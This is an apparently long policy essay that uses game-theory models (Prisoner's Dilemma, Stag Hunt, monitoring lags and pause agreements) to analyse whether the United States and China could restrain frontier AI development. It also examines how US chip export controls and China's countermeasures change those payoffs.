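A state that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether skipping a few precautions would change who wins. It probably wouldn't, so the state keeps them. When both capabilities are public, the weaker state knows exactly what it would take to win. It loses nothing by dropping every precaution, so the stronger state can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The chance of disaster is 10% with a lead of 0.9 and 90% with a lead of 0.1.

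Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to their model, so the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. How much more likely depends on the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose that one of two equal states gives up 0.1 of its safety to go faster. This might raise its chance of winning from 50% to 52.5% in a race with low decisiveness, which is hardly worth the risk, or to 99% in a very decisive one.

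They find that publishing both states' capabilities has two opposing effects. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Unless the race is highly decisive, publishing makes the world safer than leaving each state to know only its own capabilities. The Manhattan Project illustrates the benefit. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

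The American lead in AI is short, which makes comparing capabilities more dangerous if the race is also decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, as most new AI models are. Superintelligence may be different, because nobody knows what building it would take. In both models of the race, the states are already racing and the only question is how carelessly. The models therefore don't show that a country that had agreed to stop would be better off hiding what it had built.

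Sharing know-how affects the gap between leader and laggard. Copying can make second place more valuable and so reduce the gain from racing, as an earlier example showed, but a leader might also share know-how in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side needs an outside enforcer, but when being ahead is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give it up for a few discoveries.

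### Repetition and the last round

Countries that will meet again can threaten to punish each other next time for racing now. In Skyrms's example, this threat turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, but only because neither player knew which round would be the last. If two countries know that they will play exactly ten rounds, neither can be punished after the tenth, so both race in it. Since they will race in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to what economists call the folk theorem, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation in every round when nobody knows which round is the last and both countries care enough about the future.

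A country that gets AGI first may have nothing more to fear from its rival. The repeated model that Abraham and colleagues built for RAND allows for this by including a fixed chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Each holds back as long as the other does, and if either races, both race from then on.

Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and y how much more a country earns per round, while it waits, from joint restraint than from joint racing. As before, k is the gain from racing alone and c is the shared danger. If a lone racer earns no more while it waits than two racers do, RAND's condition for lasting cooperation simplifies to

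hk < c + y(1 − h)/h.

The left side is the gain from cheating, weighted by the chance that AGI arrives before the other country responds. On the right are the danger that cheating brings on and the ordinary returns it costs in later rounds. With k at 12 and c at 5, a single round is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether the threat of punishment can sustain restraint depends on h and y:

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Restraint and racing pay the same meanwhile (y = 0) | Restraint pays 1 more (y = 1) | Racing pays 1 more (y = −1) |
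|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 45% | No | Yes | No |
| 60% | No | No | No |

The threat is weaker when a breakthrough is likely to come soon, because the cheater may win before anyone can punish it. The last column shows that if racing pays 1 more in ordinary years, no value of h makes the threat work in this example, because a longer wait for AGI also means more years of forgone profit. If racing pays only 0.5 more, the threat works when h is between about 13% and 33%. In practice, racing may well pay more in ordinary years, since better models bring in revenue long before anyone builds AGI.

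Abraham and colleagues also point out that countries can punish only the cheating they detect. Suppose the chance of AGI is 30% a round, y is zero, and a cheater can hide for two rounds instead of one. The chance that AGI arrives before the other country responds rises from 30% to 51%, and the expected gain from cheating rises from 3.6 to 6.1. That is more than the danger of 5, so the agreement fails. The model keeps h the same whether or not anyone is racing. If racing brings AGI sooner, there is less time to catch a cheater.

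### When nobody can see the other side stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. A player in a Stag Hunt would give the same answer. Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes coordination hard. The players in their model are two firms, though they say it may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

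Each firm develops its technology at a steady speed until it stops, after which it can't restart. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

Early in the race, the danger may be small enough that each firm would continue whatever the other did. Later, each would rather stop if the other stopped too. In an ordinary Stag Hunt, where neither player sees the other's choice before making its own, both might still race because each expected the other to. But if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, this can't happen. The first firm to stop knows that its rival will notice, decide that a bigger lead isn't worth the danger, and stop as well. So in every equilibrium, both firms stop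 by a definite point.

Delay brings the problem back. A firm that stops has to watch its rival pull ahead, with the danger still present, until the rival finds out. If this takes too long on average, neither firm gains by stopping first, and an endless race sustains itself until disaster strikes. In Fudenberg and Koh's simplest example, this happens when the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (rα).

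λ is the rate at which disaster strikes during a race, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and r is how heavily the firm discounts the future. With the paper's values (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1), the limit is 15 units of time.

That is a very long delay, since a race in this example lasts only one unit on average before disaster. Stopping first is still worthwhile because the firm risks little for a small chance of a large gain. Per unit of current profit, a joint stop is worth 10, an endless race 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does 0.74. If the danger were lower, with λ at 0.6, the limit would fall to 7 units. Beyond the limit, an endless race becomes stable, but a joint stop remains possible.

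### Three zones of trust

So far, each firm has known that its rival would be willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be "crazy", meaning that it never stops, though a government with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs could rationally do the same. Trust here is the probability that the rival is not of this type, which is close to Kydd's definition of trust as a belief about what the other side prefers.

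With the same values, and an average delay of 2 units before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, their formulas give three zones:

| Trust in the rival | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster, in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first can pay, so an endless race between two rational firms becomes less likely as trust rises |

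In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects the other to stop at the same time, but it won't stop first. In the top zone, a firm that thought its rival was likely to keep racing would gain by stopping first, which limits how likely an endless race can be. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

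Faster news doesn't always help. Suppose trust is about 8%:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 3 units | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| 1 unit | Both race until disaster, in every equilibrium |
| Half a unit | Stopping first can pay, so an endless race is no longer certain |

A firm that has agreed to stop could keep going until it sees that its rival has stopped. When firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing, waiting is dangerous because the race continues and disaster may come first. When they learn faster, waiting carries little risk, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. Only when they learn faster still does a firm gain by stopping first, because its rival will follow almost immediately. A moderate improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement that had relied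 on both sides stopping together.

These levels of trust are low because Fudenberg and Koh chose an example in which a race soon ends in disaster and a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so they are not estimates of how much trust the United States and China need. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that nobody can restart, though a government can reopen a data centre. They note that if firms could restart, the threat of restarting might support an earlier stop, but it might also keep a race going past the point where both would otherwise have stopped.

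### Progress behind closed doors

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can slow down, pause and restart. As described earlier, racing and pacing are both equilibria when the danger is moderate. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI progress, with α and β as before. This moderate range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, so its width is (1 − g)β. The more a firm loses from its rival's progress, the wider the range of dangers over which the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

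Fudenberg and Koh also let firms threaten to race in the future. Both keep to the safe pace, and if either departs from it, both race forever. As long as the danger is not too high for the threat to be credible, it works whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. That requires only that R be above P, which is also true in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The temptation payoff, T, doesn't affect the result because a cheater whose rival responds at once never gets a lead. If monitoring were perfect and immediate, it would hardly matter which of the two games the players were in.

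T comes back when firms can hide what they have built. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival sees a firm's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and races too. The lag that an agreement can tolerate depends on the danger. As an illustration, suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.95 a year, that safety research moves at half of full speed, that firms discount the future by 10% a year, and that the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Their formulas then give:

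| Yearly rate of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which joint pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 5% | 7 months |
| 10% | 19 months |
| 20% | 40 months |
| 50% or more | Any |

If the danger is 2% a year, both firms would rather race, so monitoring can't help. At 50%, neither would want to get ahead of safety research even if nobody were watching. Monitoring matters between those levels, and the smaller the danger, the faster it has to be. Joint racing is also an equilibrium however short the monitoring lag is, so even quick disclosure doesn't guarantee a safe pace.

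The model treats a hidden system as harmless until its release, which may be wrong if a company already uses the system in its own research. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from having an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. METR has done work of this kind at Anthropic, but it would be much harder for two governments to agree on an evaluator than for an American company to choose its own.

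This advice seems to conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*, since an evaluator who reports on internal models also reveals how capable each side is. But capability reports are safer as part of an agreement than as a substitute for one. Countries that have agreed on a pace can use the reports to check whether anyone has broken the agreement. Without an agreement, the reports show a country how much safety it would have to give up to win.

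### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries and assumes that they start in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the notation used here, each country's payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. If one country secretly breaks the pause, the other restarts its own programme if it finds out in time, and both get P. If it finds out too late, the cheater gets T and the other gets S.

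A chance of being caught therefore lowers the average payoff from cheating and softens the blow to the victim. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, which lowers all four payoffs equally, this can change the game:

| Chance of catching a cheater in time | R | T | P | S | Game | Assurance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma | None is high enough |
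| 20% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Prisoner's Dilemma | None is high enough |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Stag Hunt | 33% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Stag Hunt | 7% |

Cheating becomes unattractive on average once inspectors have a 32% chance of detecting it, so they don't have to be very good. But at that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which a cautious government might find intolerable.

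The difficulty is that "in time" gets shorter. In Gan's example the leader is six months ahead, yet if it stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is because about 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from the leader's ideas spreading, and that source dries up as the gap closes. A pause freezes both countries' AI capabilities but not their supply of chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a country that breaks the pause later has more compute and catches up sooner. The other country then has less time to respond, and both have to pay for more intensive monitoring to keep the chance of detection at 32%:

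| Month of the pause | Time to answer a secret advance | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than the 1.0 from racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 | No |

In Gan's model, the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. By comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also did the same safety research and could verify it, the pause would become more valuable and could last until month 25.5. If they froze their compute as well, the agreement would have no time limit.

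Near equals have less time to catch each other cheating on an agreement. A follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it would rely on its own research rather than borrowed ideas. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, the two countries could not even begin an agreement. Near equals may want a truce more, but this result counts against Goldstein and Salib's hope that a narrower gap would favour one.

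The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and takes the lead and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the final milestone first, so the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating if only the finish mattered.

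A high risk of catastrophe gives both countries a strong reason to want a pause, but it can also take away their means of enforcing it. The payoffs above imply a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the figure in the scenario itself is 80%. At 80%, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race in response (S is above P, as in Chicken), so the threat to restart is not believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement's benefits then outweigh its drawbacks only until month 10.4.

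### What inspectors would see

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, but inspection can also make a country less secure. According to Gan's summary, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control in general is rare because the transparency needed to verify compliance can threaten countries' security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe placed AI specifically in a "dead zone" for arms control.

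An inspector who checks that an AI data centre is idle also learns where it is, how it gets its power and perhaps how to disable it. In the first example of an assurance threshold, R was 10, T was 8, P was 5 and S was 0, so a country had to be at least 71% sure that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. Suppose that inspections raise its confidence from 65% to 80% but also show the rival how to cripple its data centres, so that S, the payoff for holding back alone, falls to −5. The country still races, because the threshold has risen to 83%.

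Modest security losses from inspections would also shorten the time that a pause is worthwhile in Gan's model. If opening its sites to inspectors lowered each country's payoff by 0.3, the pause would stop being worthwhile at about month 12 instead of month 18.9.

An ideal inspection would show whether a rival had paused and reveal nothing else. The proposed methods come close to this to varying degrees. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. Counting chips reveals few research secrets, but it doesn't show what a country is doing with them. Training records are better evidence of a pause, but they may contain the methods a company most wants to protect. Confirming only how much compute a training run used, as in Bucknall and colleagues' example,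 is a promising compromise.

These are still mostly proposals. No agreement lets American or Chinese inspectors into the other country's AI data centres, and Gan leaves open whether the methods would work. In the model, reports of cheating are always true and their frequency depends only on how much the countries spend. Real inspectors would face false alarms, hidden sites and disputes over their findings. An American assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, separated three tasks: gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having a response ready in time.

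The second task may be much harder for AI than it was for missiles. Both sides can recognise an extra missile as a violation, but a secret advance in AI might be a better algorithm running on chips that the inspectors have already counted.

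## How chip export controls change the payoffs

American companies design most of the chips that inspectors would count, so the United States can slow China down without any agreement, by refusing to sell. It has done this since October 2022, with several reversals, and China has responded with controls of its own. In RAND's model, a chip shortage can encourage restraint by making racing less useful to China, but it can also discourage restraint by making it worse to come second.

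### The American rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages that October. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. It also covered machines for making advanced chips. The Bureau gave military and human rights reasons, writing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

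A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new version dropped a measure of how fast chips exchange data and added one of computing power per unit of chip area. The change was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. The presumption of denial now also applied to companies outside China with a Chinese parent. Some businesses had complained that the 2022 rule gave them no time to prepare, but the Bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up.

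The policy changed direction several times in 2025. The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April, the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits. It allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

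President Trump announced the decision on the more powerful H200 on 8 December 2025. It also covered an AMD chip, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. China could receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers had. An independent American laboratory had to test samples, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect its 25% as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

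In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's August-to-October quarter. But on 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said its forecasts included no further H200 sales to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

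In the same week, the government also restricted access to American chips rented abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the licensing rules. Since 19 November, anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre has needed a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above this limit have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exception for American companies.

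In early December 2026, Nvidia expects to sell no H200 chips to China, even though it received permission to sell them there, and Chinese companies face new limits on renting the same hardware abroad.

### China's controls

China has also contributed to its shortage of American chips by limiting its own purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that the H20 chip had hidden tracking and shut-off functions. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that by January 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that six months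 later the United States had licensed more buyers, but deliveries remained negligible, with officials in both capitals scrutinising them.

China can also withhold things the United States needs. In 2025 it put export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China controls about 70% of the world's supply, according to Charlie Andrade's essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026).

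In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports that the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. A month later the United States formally dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. If China adopts its draft, it will control the export of some AI models while the United States, whose best models are stronger, lets its companies decide whether to export theirs.

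### What the controls have done to compute

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has 18% of the chips, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Epoch attributes this partly to the export controls.

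Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction. But those 60 make up only about 27% of the world's AI compute, so the count is weak evidence of China's total.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the American total is about 20 months behind. The estimates quoted earlier put Chinese models only several months behind, so the controls seem to have affected Chinese compute more than Chinese models. One reason may be that ideas cross borders more easily than chips do. Another is that Epoch relied on customs records, so computing power that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia probably counts as Malaysia's.

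Smuggling adds an unknown amount to China's total compute. In a CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If Epoch's figures are right, China had compute equal to about 4 million Nvidia H100s in mid-2026, so one year of smuggling on that scale would add modestly to the total.

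Chinese factories are far from filling the gap. In the estimate Anthropic cited, Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

These figures don't show what would have happened without the controls. American companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones do, and would probably have bought most of the world's AI chips anyway.

### Six routes to the payoffs

Controls can affect the game in at least six ways:

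| What the controls do | What changes | Does it make restraint easier? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave China fewer chips to race with | China's gain in the chance of being first | Yes |
| Make it harder for China to use AGI if it comes second | The gap between first and second place (A − B) | No |
| End trade that both countries value | The payoff from joint restraint (R) | No |
| Suggest that the United States wants to hold China down | China's confidence in American restraint (p) | No |
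| Give the United States something to offer | China's payoff from joint restraint | Yes, unless the chips help it cheat |
| Create records of where chips are | The chance of catching a cheater | Yes |

The following example uses invented numbers to compare the first two. Suppose the shared danger, c, is 10, and being first is worth 60 more than being second. Without controls, a country that races alone raises its chance of being first by 20 percentage points, so its gain from racing, k, is 20% of 60, or 12. Because k is greater than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

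Suppose controls cut China's gain in the chance of being first from 20 points to 8. China's k falls to 4.8, so it would hold back if it were sure the United States would too. But if the controls also raise A − B from 60 to 130, k rises to 10.4 and China would race whatever the United States did.

Whether the whole game is a Stag Hunt depends on the American gain as well:

| Case | China's gain in odds | American gain in odds | A − B | China's k | American k | Game |
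|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 20 points | 20 points | 60 | 12 | 12 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Controls reduce both gains | 8 points | 8 points | 60 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Stag Hunt, threshold 48% |
| Second place also becomes worse | 8 points | 8 points | 130 | 10.4 | 10.4 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Controls reduce only China's gain | 8 points | 20 points | 60 | 4.8 | 12 | Mixed, and both race |

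In the last row, China has Stag Hunt preferences, while the United States still has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. The United States races whatever China does, and China, knowing this, races too. Controls that reduce only China's temptation to race therefore don't lead either country to hold back.

The American gain from sprinting could also fall if the controls left the United States far enough ahead. A country with a 90% chance of being first can add at most 10 percentage points by sprinting, so its k can't exceed 6 in this example. A modest lead may not be enough, since in the winner-takes-all model by Roussel and colleagues, a race was hardest to avoid when the leader had about a 79% chance of winning.

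The stakes would have to rise a long way to cancel the benefit. With China's gain at 8 points, the Prisoner's Dilemma returns only when A − B, the gap in value between first and second place, passes 125. If first place is still worth 100, second place must be worth less than −25, so China would have to expect AGI in American hands to leave it worse off than if nobody had built it. In RAND's model, second place always has a positive value.

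That expectation is plausible. A country that is short of chips may be unable to run AGI widely even if it copies the model. Chinese officials might also reason that a government willing to cut off chips in 2022 would cut off AGI too. The compute figures suggest that the controls have reduced China's odds, but nobody has measured how they have affected its fear of losing, so it is uncertain whether they raise or lower k overall.

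Controls might also raise c if they made Chinese developers cut corners to keep up. The experiment on falling behind found only weak evidence that people who trail take more risks, so this worry is reasonable but not yet well supported.

### Trade as a reason to hold back

Trade can support restraint if each country expects to lose it by racing. Suppose trade is worth 5 to each country and continues only while both hold back. R rises by 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, so the assurance threshold becomes k/(c + 5). If k is 12 and c is 10, this changes the game from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 80%.

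The threat of losing trade can discourage China from racing only if the trade depends on whether China races. If the United States bans a sale either way, China can't lose that sale by racing. The 2022 and 2023 rules were close to such a ban, because they tied licences to military and human rights risks, and China could not have earned an exemption by training its models more slowly.

The lost trade in chips looks small beside the rest of Nvidia's business, but sales under a strict licensing system don't show how much China would buy in an open market. The $2.4 billion of H200 sales was about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter, and the company expects $130 billion in the next one without China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). According to the China Focus essay, Intel, Qualcomm and some other American chipmakers have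 earned more in China than at home. Babic and Wong add that American households benefit from cheaper electronics.

If reaching AGI first is worth anything like what Aschenbrenner thinks, losing a few billion dollars of trade a quarter hardly affects the payoffs. But if AGI is far off or not decisive, that lost trade may be one of the largest costs of the controls.

### Trust

In the Stag Hunt with a threshold of 48%, China holds back if it thinks the United States is 60% likely to do the same. If the controls lower that estimate to 40%, China races, even though the controls have made racing less attractive. So controls can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt and still leave both countries racing.

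China Focus says the controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that they must not depend on any other power for technology critical to national security. That belief is understandable, since even the January 2026 rule, which loosened the controls, begins by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Someone in Beijing could reasonably take this to mean that the United States would use a pause to get further ahead.

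Even if the controls are a response to China's own military use of AI, as an American official could argue, they could still convince China that the United States has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. In a security dilemma, even defensive measures can have this effect.

The reversals may do as much damage as the restrictions. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States stopped H20 sales, allowed them, allowed the H200 and then tightened the rules on rented computing power. In the months before the last change, Kessler was pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A Chinese company that planned to use American chips would be relying on a policy that has rarely lasted a year. If the United States offered steady access in return for restraint, China would have good reason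 to doubt the offer.

### Chips as a concession

On paper, the United States did not make H200 sales conditional on Chinese restraint. The conditions in the January rule cover American supply, laboratory tests and customer screening, and none requires China to slow its AI development or share safety findings. The United States gave China access to chips it had withheld for years in exchange for a share of the revenue.

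Chips could still be part of a deal. The US could pair the threat of throttling that Salib proposes with an offer to relax the controls. But China could use the chips to break the agreement.

Take the Stag Hunt in the table, where each country's k is 4.8 and the threshold is 48%. Suppose the United States supplies chips worth 3 to China for as long as China holds back:

| What the chips can do | China's k | China's threshold | American threshold |
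|---|---|---|---|
| No chips supplied | 4.8 | 48% | 48% |
| Chips that can't help China race | 4.8 | 37% | 48% |
| Chips that raise China's gain in odds from 8 to 16 points | 9.6 | 59% | 65% |

Chips that can't help China race make it easier for China to hold back. Chips that can help it race make it harder for both countries to hold back, because China gains more by cheating and the United States loses more if China cheats. A concession worth 3 is too small to offset this.

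Renting computing power to Chinese customers would be a safer concession than selling them chips. The United States can't easily take back an H200 once it is in a Chinese data centre, though Washington can refuse to sell more. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer within hours. The November rule restricts this kind of access, but its licensing system could also be used to grant it with conditions.

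Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the rule appeared as President Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping in Asia. The rule is consistent with two explanations. The administration may have tightened the controls to have something to trade, which would explain the timing. Or it may have simply wanted to close a loophole, in which case China may have arrived at the talks with less reason to trust it.

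### Counting chips

Licensing produces information that could help verify an agreement. Under the January rule, an exporter has to report a chip's performance and list remote users in China and several other countries. The November rule gives data centres a reason to find out which of their customers have Chinese parent companies and how much computing power each one uses. A pause that limited compute would need records like these.

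American officials currently learn about Chinese customers, while Chinese officials learn nothing comparable about OpenAI or Google. Tracking also looks different to the country being tracked, as China's suspicions about the H20 showed. A system that both sides could inspect might be more acceptable than one that sends information to Washington.

Tracking most of a country's chips may not be enough, because a cheater would use the untracked ones. If a dangerous training run needed 100,000 chips and China had 20,000 untracked, it would have to divert some tracked chips to do the run in secret. With 200,000 untracked, it could do the run without touching the tracked chips, so records of those would be little help.

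The controls make this problem worse over time by encouraging China to build its own chips. Epoch can estimate each country's compute from outside partly because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. Chips that China makes and packages at home would not appear in those plants' records. Inspectors would have to count them at Chinese factories, which would require the kind of agreement that the controls were supposed to make unnecessary.

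### Whether the time is worth the cost

Supporters of the export controls think they are working. Babic and Wong disagree, but they quote the historian Chris Miller's view that the controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead.

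Someone who wants a pause also has a good reason to support the controls. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly breaks an agreement catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader. An American government that controls the supply of chips would therefore have longer to notice and respond, so it could trust China more. The argument that the controls can support an agreement is stronger than the argument that they can replace one.

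But successful export controls could make the United States less interested in an agreement. In the earlier footrace example, a country with a 90% chance of winning preferred the race to a truce. A large lead reduces the temptation to cheat on a pause, but it also gives the leader more to lose by agreeing to a pause that gives up the lead.

Critics make two arguments. The commercial one is that the United States should want China to depend on American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Kessler argued in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Perry World House describes this as a change of strategy. The Biden administration tried to delay Chinese frontier AI, while the Trump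 administration wanted as much of the world as possible to run on American hardware, partly to keep its leverage. The November rule suggests a partial return to the strategy of delay.

The other argument is that the controls can't achieve their purpose. A China Focus essay uses the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for successful economic pressure. The country applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must be unable to buy the goods elsewhere, and the concession demanded must be small enough for the target to accept. The essay argues that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions.

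This is only partly convincing for AI chips. Much of the essay's evidence concerns ordinary goods, such as imports that moved from China to Vietnam and Mexico. China can't easily replace Nvidia's best chips, as Huawei's output shows, so the second condition largely holds for now. Nvidia can apparently do without Chinese sales, judging by its latest forecast, although rare earths give China leverage of its own. The third condition is the hardest to meet. If China believes it is being asked to accept permanent American superiority, no loss of chips is likely to make it agree. Mutual restraint would be a smaller demand, but the United States has never tied the controls to it.

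Much of the disagreement is about timing. If AGI is three years away and China needs ten to match American chips, the controls will constrain China until AGI arrives, and the self-reliance that critics warn about will come too late to affect the race. If AGI takes 15 years, China may reach it with a chip industry whose output the United States can neither restrict nor count, and the United States will have used up its leverage without getting any restraint in return.

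## What the two governments' words and actions reveal

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to restrain frontier AI if the other does the same, so nobody has seen either government make the choice that distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. But some of the things governments do before such a choice are more likely in one game than in the other.

### Signs that would separate the games

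| What to look for | In a Stag Hunt | In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| An offer to hold back if the rival does | Likely, and the government would keep its word if it trusted its rival | Likely too, but the government would race if it could get away with it |
| Spending on verification | Likely, because the government needs to know what its rival is doing | Likely only if the checks would make cheating unprofitable |
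| Behaviour after the rival holds back | The government holds back too, and continues to | The government races |
| Cheating on an agreement | Only when the government doubts its rival | Even when the government is sure of its rival |

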